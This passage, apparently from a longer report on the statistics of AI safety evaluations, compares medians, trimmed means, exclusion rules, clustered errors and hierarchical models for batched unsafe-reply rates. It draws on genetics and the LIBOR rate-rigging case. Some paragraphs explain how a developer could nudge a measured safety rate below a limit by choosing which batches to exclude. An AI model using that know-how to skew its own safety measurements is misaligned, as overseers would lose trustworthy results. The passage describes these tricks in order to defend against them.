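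| 30%, unwanted effects unrelated to strength | 0.404 (70.4%) | 0.115 (25.4%) | 0.016 (6.0%) |
| 10%, unwanted effects larger in stronger variants | 0.189 (53.5%) | 0.131 (32.4%) | 0.412 (57.5%) |
| 30%, unwanted effects larger in stronger variants | 0.427 (93.5%) | 0.428 (83.9%) | 0.697 (86.9%) |

The weighted median did much better than the weighted mean in the first two rows, but in the second it still gave a false positive a quarter of the time. In that setting, each of the 25 variants had a 30% chance of being invalid, so more than half were invalid in fewer than 2% of datasets. Staying under the 50% limit guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data. In a finite sample, bad values on one side still pull the median towards them.

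Doubling the number of participants from 10,000 to 20,000 reduced the weighted median's average error from 0.139 to 0.115 but raised false positives from 21.8% to 25.4%, because the standard error shrank faster than the bias. A safety evaluator who adds trials to every batch could likewise get a narrower interval that is more likely to exclude the true rate.

The weights caused the poor results in the last two rows, where the invalid variants were also the strongest and so received the most weight. The simple median, which ignores weights, had a much lower false-positive rate in these cases.

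Bowden and colleagues also tried reducing the weight of variants that disagreed with the weighted mean. This usually helped when few variants were invalid, but when 30% were invalid in the second row's setting, it raised the false-positive rate from 25.4% to 35.9%. The invalid variants tended to agree with one another, so the procedure often kept them and excluded valid ones. A filter for evaluation batches could make the same mistake if several batches share a fault.

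On real data, weighting had the opposite effect. The researchers used 185 variants to study HDL cholesterol. People with higher HDL tend to have less heart disease, but drug trials had suggested that raising HDL does not prevent it. The weighted mean implied that a rise of one standard deviation lowers the odds of disease by 22%, and the simple median implied 23%. The weighted median gave 7%, which was compatible with no effect. For LDL cholesterol, which trials had shown to be harmful, all the methods found an effect.

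Geneticists have alternatives to the median that do not require a majority of variants to be valid. The review *Causal inference in health and disease* describes mode-based methods, which group variants with similar estimates and use the largest group. Suppose eight of 20 evaluation batches are sound, with rates near 4%, and the other 12 are broken in different ways, with rates scattered from 10% to 90%. The median would be wrong, but the largest group would still be near 4%. But if nine of the broken batches shared a grader that flagged every reply, the largest group would be at 100%.

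None of these methods can correct an analysis in which every input has the same flaw. *Using Mendelian randomization to determine causal effects of maternal pregnancy (intrauterine) exposures* describes such a case. When researchers ask whether a trait in the mother affects the same trait in her child, all the genetic variants are likely to be invalid, since the child may inherit them too. A grader that scores every batch creates a similar problem, since any bias it has can affect all of them.

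A weighted median is useful when batches differ in size, but a fault can change the number of trials in a batch. Suppose 20 machines each run for an hour. Nineteen complete 500 trials each, while the last returns empty replies immediately and completes 10,000. If empty replies count as safe, the faulty batch has an unsafe rate of 0% and contains 51% of the trials. An ordinary weighted median would then be 0%, while the unweighted median would stay near 4%. Evaluators can avoid this distortion by fixing batch sizes in advance or capping the weights.

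Bowden and colleagues assume that the variants are uncorrelated and that all the valid ones point to the same causal effect. Geneticists can choose variants that people inherit independently, but evaluation batches normally share a model and often a grader, and their true rates may differ. Bowden and colleagues advise reporting several methods that rely on different assumptions, since a finding that holds under all of them is more plausible.

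### How banks could move a trimmed mean

LIBOR was meant to show what it cost large banks to borrow from one another. Each working day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which the UK's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million, 16 banks submitted rates for US dollars until February 2011. Dollar LIBOR was the average of the eight rates left after removing the four highest and four lowest, which is a 25% trimmed mean. The New York Fed has noted that a bank did not have to prove it could borrow at the rate it submitted.

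Barclays' traders held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR. Between January 2005 and May 2009, they made at least 173 requests for dollar LIBOR submissions that would suit them. The regulator compared 111 requests with Barclays' submissions and found that about 70% of the submissions matched the request.

The changes were small enough to escape trimming. One of the employees who submitted the rates moved them by one or two *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. In March 2006, a trader with about $80 billion of contracts due to reset asked for a low three-month rate. The submitter chose 4.90%, while admitting that 4.91% was the right figure. On $80 billion over three months, one basis point is worth about $2 million. If one bank changes its rate by one basis point, an average of eight banks' rates moves by at most an eighth of a basis point, but that would still be worth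 $250,000.

Some traders wanted Barclays' rate to be so extreme that the calculation would exclude it. An excluded rate can still shift the average, as Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) explain in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* They use the Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012, when seven banks took part and the calculation removed one rate from each end. If the bank with the lowest rate had matched the highest, the calculation would have removed the second-lowest rate, 3.99%, and included the highest, 4.03%, raising the average of the five remaining rates by 0.8 basis points.

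The same thing happens with batch means. If there are 20 sound batches of 500 trials each, with a true rate of 4%, and a grader fault turns the lowest batch mean into 100%, a 10% trimmed mean excludes the faulty batch. But it also loses one low mean and gains one high one, so it rises by about 0.14 percentage points, while the pooled mean rises by almost 5.

Eisl and colleagues repeated their calculation for three-month rates on about 1,900 days from 2005 to 2012. They included Euribor, the equivalent benchmark for euros, which removes 15% of submissions from each end. The table shows how many basis points, on average, banks could have moved each benchmark by raising the lowest submissions to match the highest.

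| Benchmark | Number of banks | One bank, trimmed mean | Three banks, trimmed mean | Three banks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 or 8 | 1.13 | 3.47 | more than 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 16 to 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor | about 40 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The aggregate was harder to move in larger panels, and the median was usually harder to move than the trimmed mean. The exception was the Australian panel, where three colluding banks made up close to half of the panel. There the median moved the most and the plain mean the least.

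A few banks could also move the rate further when the other submissions were more spread out. Three banks could have moved the dollar rate by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15 afterwards, when the financial crisis drove the banks' submissions apart. Bad evaluation batches can likewise move the aggregate further when the sound batches differ more, as in the earlier example with two clusters.

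Coordination could overcome the protection of a large panel. One Barclays trader spent about two months preparing to push down Euribor on 19 March 2007 and asked traders at other panel banks for help. Afterwards the trader told one of them that "the trick is you must not do this alone".

During the financial crisis, the problem changed from collusion to a shared fear of looking weak. A high submission could suggest that a bank was in trouble, so managers at Barclays told staff to keep its submissions close to those of other banks. On 29 November 2007, a submitter planned to submit 5.50% for one-month dollars, when Barclays saw a market offer of 5.60%. Managers overruled the submitter, and Barclays submitted 5.30%.

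Barclays believed that other banks were submitting rates that were too low. From September 2007 to December 2008, its own three-month dollar rate was among the four highest, or tied for that position, 89% of the time. If Barclays was right, trimming often removed one of the more accurate submissions. Barclays had an interest in making that argument, but any trimmed mean can discard the best input as an outlier when most of the inputs are wrong in the same direction.

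Eisl and colleagues found that banks' positions in the ranking changed so much from day to day that a suspicious move looked like an ordinary one. Submissions alone were therefore not enough to identify the manipulation, and investigators relied on emails, messages and phone calls. Small faults in evaluation batches are just as hard to detect from the batch means.

The Wheatley Review (2012), an inquiry for the UK government, focused on improving the banks' submissions. It recommended that banks support their rates with records of real transactions, that outside auditors check the banks, and that panels be as large as possible. It also recommended delaying publication of each bank's submissions by at least three months, partly because traders could use them to estimate how much a false rate would move the result. But economists at the University of Amsterdam concluded that the rates would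 remain open to collusion after the planned reforms (*UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels*, 2017).

A broken grader distorts results by accident, but a developer that runs its own safety tests and must stay below a limit may have a financial interest in the result. If the limit is 4% and the measured rate is 4.1%, lowering the rate by 0.14 points is enough to bring it under the limit. An outside evaluator could make such a shift harder to arrange by choosing the aggregation rule in advance, keeping the batch results from the developer until the rate is final, and checking a sample of transcripts from every batch.

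## Robust aggregation compared with repair, exclusion and hierarchical models

If some batches may be bad, an evaluator setting a rule in advance can choose to find the faults and rerun those batches, exclude them by a preset criterion, keep every batch and model the variation between them, or take a median or trimmed mean. Researchers have mostly studied these approaches separately, so it helps to apply them all to the same data.

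Suppose that in the running example the 18 sound batches of 500 trials each record 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26 and 28 unsafe replies. These counts total 360, and their spread is typical for a true rate of 4%. The timed-out batch records none, and the batch with the faulty grader records 300. The results for this example come from direct calculation, not from a published study.

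### Finding the fault and rerunning the batch

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a correct output that should pass all the graders. It also says a 0% success rate over many trials probably means the task is broken. In a safety test, a 0% rate could just as well mean that the model refuses every request, so the evaluator needs a way to distinguish the two. One way to check the grader is to plant replies already known to be safe or unsafe in each batch, such as 25 clear examples of each. A grader that flags everything will wrongly flag all 25 safe replies, however the tested model behaves. The evaluator can identify time-outs from the logs.

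In the example, the evaluator can regrade the stored transcripts of the 60% batch and rerun the timed-out batch with a longer limit, which takes only 500 new trials. If the two repaired batches have about 20 unsafe replies each, the pooled rate is 4.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.6% to 4.4%. Repair also handles atypical batches correctly, because if the model really complies 40% of the time in one language, a rerun will give about 40% again.

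The main danger in rerunning batches is choosing them by their rates. Suppose all 20 batches are sound, and the evaluator reruns any batch with a rate above 5% once and keeps the new result. On average this replaces about two batches and lowers the expected overall rate from 4% to 3.83%, a bias almost as large as the standard error. Rerunning batches because of time-outs or misgraded planted replies avoids most of this bias, provided those faults are unrelated to how the model behaved.

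Repair works only for faults that someone can detect. If the same lenient grader scores every batch, a rerun will reproduce its errors.

### Excluding batches by a preset rule

Sometimes a rerun is too expensive or fails again. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) has a small example of good practice. One of its 100 planned simulation replications still failed the computational checks after a targeted retry, so the researchers summarised the other 99 and disclosed the exclusion in a note to the table.

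An exclusion rule can be based on how an evaluation batch was run or on its results. A rule of the first kind, a process rule, might exclude any batch in which more than 5% of trials time out or the grader misjudges more than two planted replies. It would exclude both bad batches in the example and leave 360 unsafe replies in 9,000 trials, or 4.0%, again with an interval from 3.6% to 4.4%. It would keep the language with a 40% unsafe rate if its logs showed neither problem.

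An outcome rule excludes batches whose rates are too far from the rest, as Jain and Orlitsky's filter does. With a limit of three standard deviations from the median, it gives the same 4.0%. If all 20 batches were sound and shared a 4% rate, the rule would exclude at least one about 5% of the time. But if the sound batches' true rates had a standard deviation of one percentage point, it would exclude about one sound batch per evaluation.

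Either kind of rule can change the estimand. If time-outs are common only in one language, excluding the affected batches removes that language from the average. An evaluator can bound the effect by filling in extreme values, as with trials that never ran. In the example, the average over all 20 batches would be 3.6% if the two excluded batches had true rates of 0%, and 13.6% if both rates were 100%. The range is wide because nothing is known about a tenth of the intended trials.

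### Keeping every batch and widening the interval

A more cautious evaluator can keep the pooled mean and correct only its uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. The usual formula treats every trial as independent. The clustered formula also considers each pair of results in the same cluster, such as two questions about the same passage, and adds the product of their deviations from the mean. If results in a cluster tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

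For K batches of equal size, the formula reduces almost exactly to

standard error = √(Σ(r_k − r̄)²) / K,

where r_k is the rate in batch k and r̄ is the pooled rate. The number of trials per batch no longer appears, because the spread of the batch rates already reflects it.

Miller applied the method to real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics questions into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Miller advises reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

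The software library *evalci* (2026) has made the method easier to use by including clustered errors. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a related method for agents that operate computer programs. This method averages results within each program, then estimates uncertainty by resampling test scenarios, settings and repeated runs.

In the running example, the clustered standard error is 2.75 percentage points, 11 times the usual one. The pooled mean is still 6.6%, but its 95% interval now runs from 1.2% to 12.0% instead of 6.1% to 7.1%. The interval includes the true rate but is too wide to be of much use.

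Clustered errors are also unreliable with few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 mathematics problems from a larger pool and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the ordinary interval contained that score 51% of the time. An interval from resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered errors, contained it 85% of the time, rising to 93% with 20 templates. For sets of 40 programming tasks, resampling whole code repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single repository provides no information about how repositories differ.

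Qiu's solution is to estimate this variation from earlier evaluations and multiply the ordinary standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same source. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average success rate when problems came from few sources. Even a tiny correlation matters when batches are large. If sound batches have an average rate of 4% and their true rates have a standard deviation of one point, ρ is only 0.0026. With 500 trials per batch, the standard error still increases by about 50%.

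### Modelling the variation between batches

A *hierarchical model*, such as the random-effects model that metrologists use, estimates the overall rate, the rate in each batch and the variation between batches together. A simple version uses *log-odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a rate has to lie between 0 and 1. A rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, 4% has −3.18 and 60% has 0.41. If y_k is the number of unsafe replies in batch k, the model is

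y_k ~ Binomial(m, p_k)

log(p_k/(1 − p_k)) = μ + u_k

u_k ~ Normal(0, τ²).

Here μ is the log-odds in a typical batch, u_k is the difference between batch k's log-odds and μ, and τ is the standard deviation of those differences. If τ is zero, all the batches share one rate. Otherwise the model pulls each batch's estimate towards μ, most strongly for small batches because they contain the least information.

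*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning items. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was instead midway between the two subjects. This is a different estimand because it weights coding and reasoning equally. An evaluator interested in performance on the dataset's actual mix of items would still want the 78%.

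HiBayES is *Bayesian*, meaning that the user specifies beforehand, in a prior, which parameter values are plausible. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that this gives researchers some freedom, but argue that others can inspect and criticise choices that are stated openly. The prior for τ matters when there are few batches. In the example above, they used a prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds for the spread between subjects, although coding and reasoning turned out to differ by about 1.8. Thousands of answers can outweigh such a prior in estimates of each subject's rate. At a 4% rate, however, 0.1 in log-odds is only about 0.4 percentage points, so evaluators whose languages might differ by several points should choose a wider prior.

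The Bayesian approach has a practical advantage with small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. The usual and clustered standard errors both rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), and when questions came in groups, intervals from both contained the true rate too rarely. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. That model uses a beta distribution for the variation in group rates, and its main parameter is the average rate rather than the typical one.

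Bowyer and colleagues also point out that the usual interval has zero width when a model passes or fails every question. For the timed-out batch, which had no unsafe replies in 500 trials, it would run from 0% to 0%. The simple Bayesian interval they recommend extends to about 0.7%, which is still far below 4%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the batch's result.

A hierarchical model can also include known differences between batches, with separate terms for the language and the grader. To separate the two, the evaluator has to assign some graders to more than one language. If each grader scores only one language, the evaluator can't use any model to determine whether a high rate comes from the grader or the language.

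### What a broken batch does to the model

The normal distribution makes extreme batches very unlikely, so the fitted distribution widens and shifts to accommodate them. Suppose 19 sound batches each record 4% and one broken batch records 60%. The model's maximum-likelihood estimate of the typical rate is then about 4.7%. If the broken batch records 100% instead, the estimate rises to about 5.9%, while the median stays at 4%. The estimate rises because 100% is much further from 4% in log-odds than 60% is.

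In the running example, the broken batches at 0% and 60% shift the estimated typical rate in opposite directions, and the result is 4.1%. They distort τ more, raising it from about zero to about 1.0, so the hierarchical model treats the two faults as large variation between batches in the tested model's behaviour. The interval for the typical rate is then 2.7% to 6.4%, and the average rate implied by the hierarchical model is 6.1%.

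Comparing the model's predictions with the data would reveal the problem. With τ at 1.0, about six of the 20 batches should fall outside 1.6% to 10.5%, but only the two broken ones do. *The impact of using different random-effects models in meta-analysis* (2026) describes a similar check in a study of children born preterm. Extreme results were more common than a normal model predicted, so the researchers compared seven models.

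One remedy is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution*, developed a version for combining medical studies. It multiplies each study's usual weight by

(ν + 1)/(ν + d²),

where d is the study's distance from the centre in standard deviations and ν controls how heavy the tails are. With ν = 4, a batch one standard deviation away keeps its full weight. If the sound batches share a rate, the 60% batch is about 39 standard deviations away and keeps only 0.3% of its weight. The method estimates ν from the data. Its breakdown point is at most 1/(ν + 1), which is 20% for ν = 4.

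In one example from the paper's 2024 version, 17 studies measured how much more often older men died after a hip fracture. The estimated average effect was 1.357 with the normal model and 1.252 with the t model. The estimated standard deviation between studies fell from 0.26 with the normal model to zero with the t model, so a single outlying study could explain nearly all of the apparent variation.

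A two-component model goes further and gives broken batches their own distribution. For safety rates, a simple choice is to assume that a broken batch is equally likely to record any number of unsafe replies from 0 to m:

Pr(y) = (1 − ε) × Binomial(y; m, p) + ε/(m + 1).

With ε = 10%, this gives each of the 18 sound batches in the example at most a 1.3% chance of being broken. For the 0% and 60% batches, the chance is above 99.99%. The estimate of p is 4.0%, with an interval from about 3.6% to 4.4%.

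The model is much worse at separating mildly faulty batches from sound ones. It would give a batch with 32 unsafe replies, or 6.4%, about a 7% chance of being broken, so it would mostly keep the batch, as Jain and Orlitsky's filter would. It would also treat a sound language with 40% unsafe replies as certainly broken. The formula could include variation among sound batches, but the evaluator would then have to decide how much variation still counts as sound.

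### An interval for the median

The median requires no such model, and an evaluator can use the 5th and 16th smallest of the 20 batch rates as the ends of an interval for it. If at most two batches are bad and the others are independent draws from one distribution, this interval contains the median of that distribution with probability at least 96.9%.

To see why, let M be the median of the sound distribution. The interval lies entirely above M only if the 5th rate is above M, which means that at most four of the 20 rates are at or below M. At most four of the sound rates can then be at or below M, whatever the bad batches recorded. Each sound rate is at or below M with a probability of at least one half. With 18 sound batches, the chance that four or fewer are at or below M is therefore at most

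(1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060)/2¹⁸ = 4,048/262,144 = 1.54%.

The numbers in brackets count the ways of choosing zero to four batches out of 18. The same argument gives 1.54% for the chance that the interval lies entirely below M. The two chances add up to 3.1%, so the interval covers M at least 96.9% of the time. The coverage is higher if fewer than two batches are bad.

In the example, the 5th rate is 3.2% and the 16th is 4.8%, so the evaluator can report a median of 4.0% with an interval from 3.2% to 4.8%. This interval is twice as wide as the one after repair, but the evaluator does not need to know which batches are bad to compute it.

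The same interval has at least 95.1% coverage with three bad batches and 92.3% with four. With five or more, one end of the interval may be a bad batch's value, so the interval could stretch to 0% or 100%.

The interval is for the rate in a typical sound batch, so it may exclude the average rate if the sound batches differ. It also depends on the sound batches varying independently, so it does not allow for errors that every batch shares. For rare failures, the evaluator has to merge batches into blocks, then count blocks instead of batches.

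### The same batches under each method

The table applies each method to the running example. The repaired result assumes that the two new batches have about 20 unsafe replies each.

| Method | Main assumption | Estimand | Estimate and 95% interval | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and rerun | Checks detect the faults | Average over all batches | 4.0% (3.6% to 4.4%) | Misses hidden or shared faults |
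| Exclude by a process rule | Faults are unrelated to the model's behaviour | Average over the batches kept | 4.0% (3.6% to 4.4%) | May remove a whole condition |
| Pooled mean, clustered error | Every batch is valid | Average over all batches | 6.6% (1.2% to 12.0%) | Broken batches shift the estimate |
| Normal hierarchical model | Log-odds follow a normal curve | Rate in a typical batch | 4.1% (2.7% to 6.4%) | Treats faults as real variation |
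| Two-component model | Most batches share one rate | Rate in the main group | 4.0% (3.6% to 4.4%) | Treats unusual sound batches as broken |
| Median of batch means | Few batches are bad | Rate in a typical sound batch | 4.0% (3.2% to 4.8%) | Ignores sound minorities |

The methods differ more when the unusual batch is sound. Suppose 19 languages each have a rate of 4% and one has 40%. Repair and the process rule both leave the average at 5.8%, because there is no fault to fix or exclude. The two-component model and the median give about 4%. The normal model estimates a typical rate of about 4.5% and a rate of about 39% for the unusual language. An evaluator who has already repaired the known faults can learn more from a hierarchical model than from a median. Before the repairs, the median is safer, because a faulty batch doesn't shift it much and the evaluator doesn't have to diagnose the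 fault.

Published comparisons favour hierarchical models for sound but structured data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares ordinary intervals, two kinds of resampling and hierarchical Bayesian models. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how reasoning effort affected performance were four times as stable as those from resampling whole clusters. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped similar prompts in a hierarchical model and reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which covers 22 language models on three benchmarks, hierarchical models gave similar estimates to simple averages, often with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions.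 None of these comparisons reports a test with deliberately broken batches or a median of batch means.

In medical statistics, *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption* (Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models in 22 simulated scenarios, most with 14 or 26 studies. The models differed little in bias but more in how often their intervals contained the true value. The researchers suggest starting with the normal model and using the others to check whether the conclusions hold. Their simulated studies varied in unusual ways, but none had a fault comparable to a grader that flags everything.

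For deliberately corrupted inputs, the closest comparison comes from distributed machine learning. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each participant is honest. It alternates between computing a weighted average and updating those probabilities from each participant's distance to that average. In one test, 20 participants trained an image classifier together, and the malicious ones reversed their updates and made them four times as large. The table shows the classifier's final accuracy, with a range where two ways of distributing the data gave different results.

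| Aggregation method | 20% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 84% | 63% to 64% |
| Median | 85% | 64% to 65% |
| Geometric median | 86% | 74% to 78% |
| MultiKrum | 90% | 88% |
| Bayesian method | 89% to 90% | 88% |

The researchers set the trimmed mean and MultiKrum using the true number of malicious participants, whereas the Bayesian method had to estimate it. The Bayesian method's success suggests that modelling which participants are honest can work better than taking a median when many inputs are bad. But each update contains a great many values, which makes a reversed update easy to recognise. A batch in a safety evaluation has only one rate, so a model has much less evidence for separating honest batches from broken ones.

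### Choosing a rule and publishing the results

The running example also shows how much an evaluator who has seen the data can change the estimate by choosing which batches to exclude. Pooling all the batches gives 6.6%, excluding only the 60% batch gives 3.8%, and excluding only the 0% batch gives 6.9%. Either exclusion is easy to justify because both batches are broken. A developer that wanted a rate below 4% could investigate only the 60% batch and exclude it.

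Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, used a trimmed mean for batched results, though to measure capability rather than safety. They tested models that process images and text with 61 prompts and removed the highest and lowest 10% of the accuracies. They chose the 10% "based on empirical observation", so it is unclear whether another share would have changed the results, but they published the accuracy for every prompt, so readers can check. One of the prompts told the model to act as a careless student, so a low score there could mean that the model followed the instruction, not that something went wrong.

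*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistics package for evaluations that supports only means because they "capture tailed behavior that medians mask". That is a good reason to report the mean, but a broken grader can still distort it. Evaluators can publish both the mean and the median without extra work.

Before the run, the evaluator should write down the estimand, the checks for faults, the rule for reruns and exclusions, and the method of aggregation. If the rule later turns out to be unsuitable, the evaluator can report the results from both that rule and a better one, and explain the change. The published results should include the numbers of trials and unsafe replies in every batch, before and after any repair. They should also list every batch the checks flagged, including those that turned out to be sound, with the cause if known.

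For the running example, a short report could give a mean of 6.6% and a median of 4.0% (3.2% to 4.8%) for the original 20 batches. It would then explain that one batch timed out and that a faulty grader scored another, and give the repaired mean of 4.0% (3.6% to 4.4%). A reader who doubted the diagnosis of the 60% batch could put it back and recalculate the rate.
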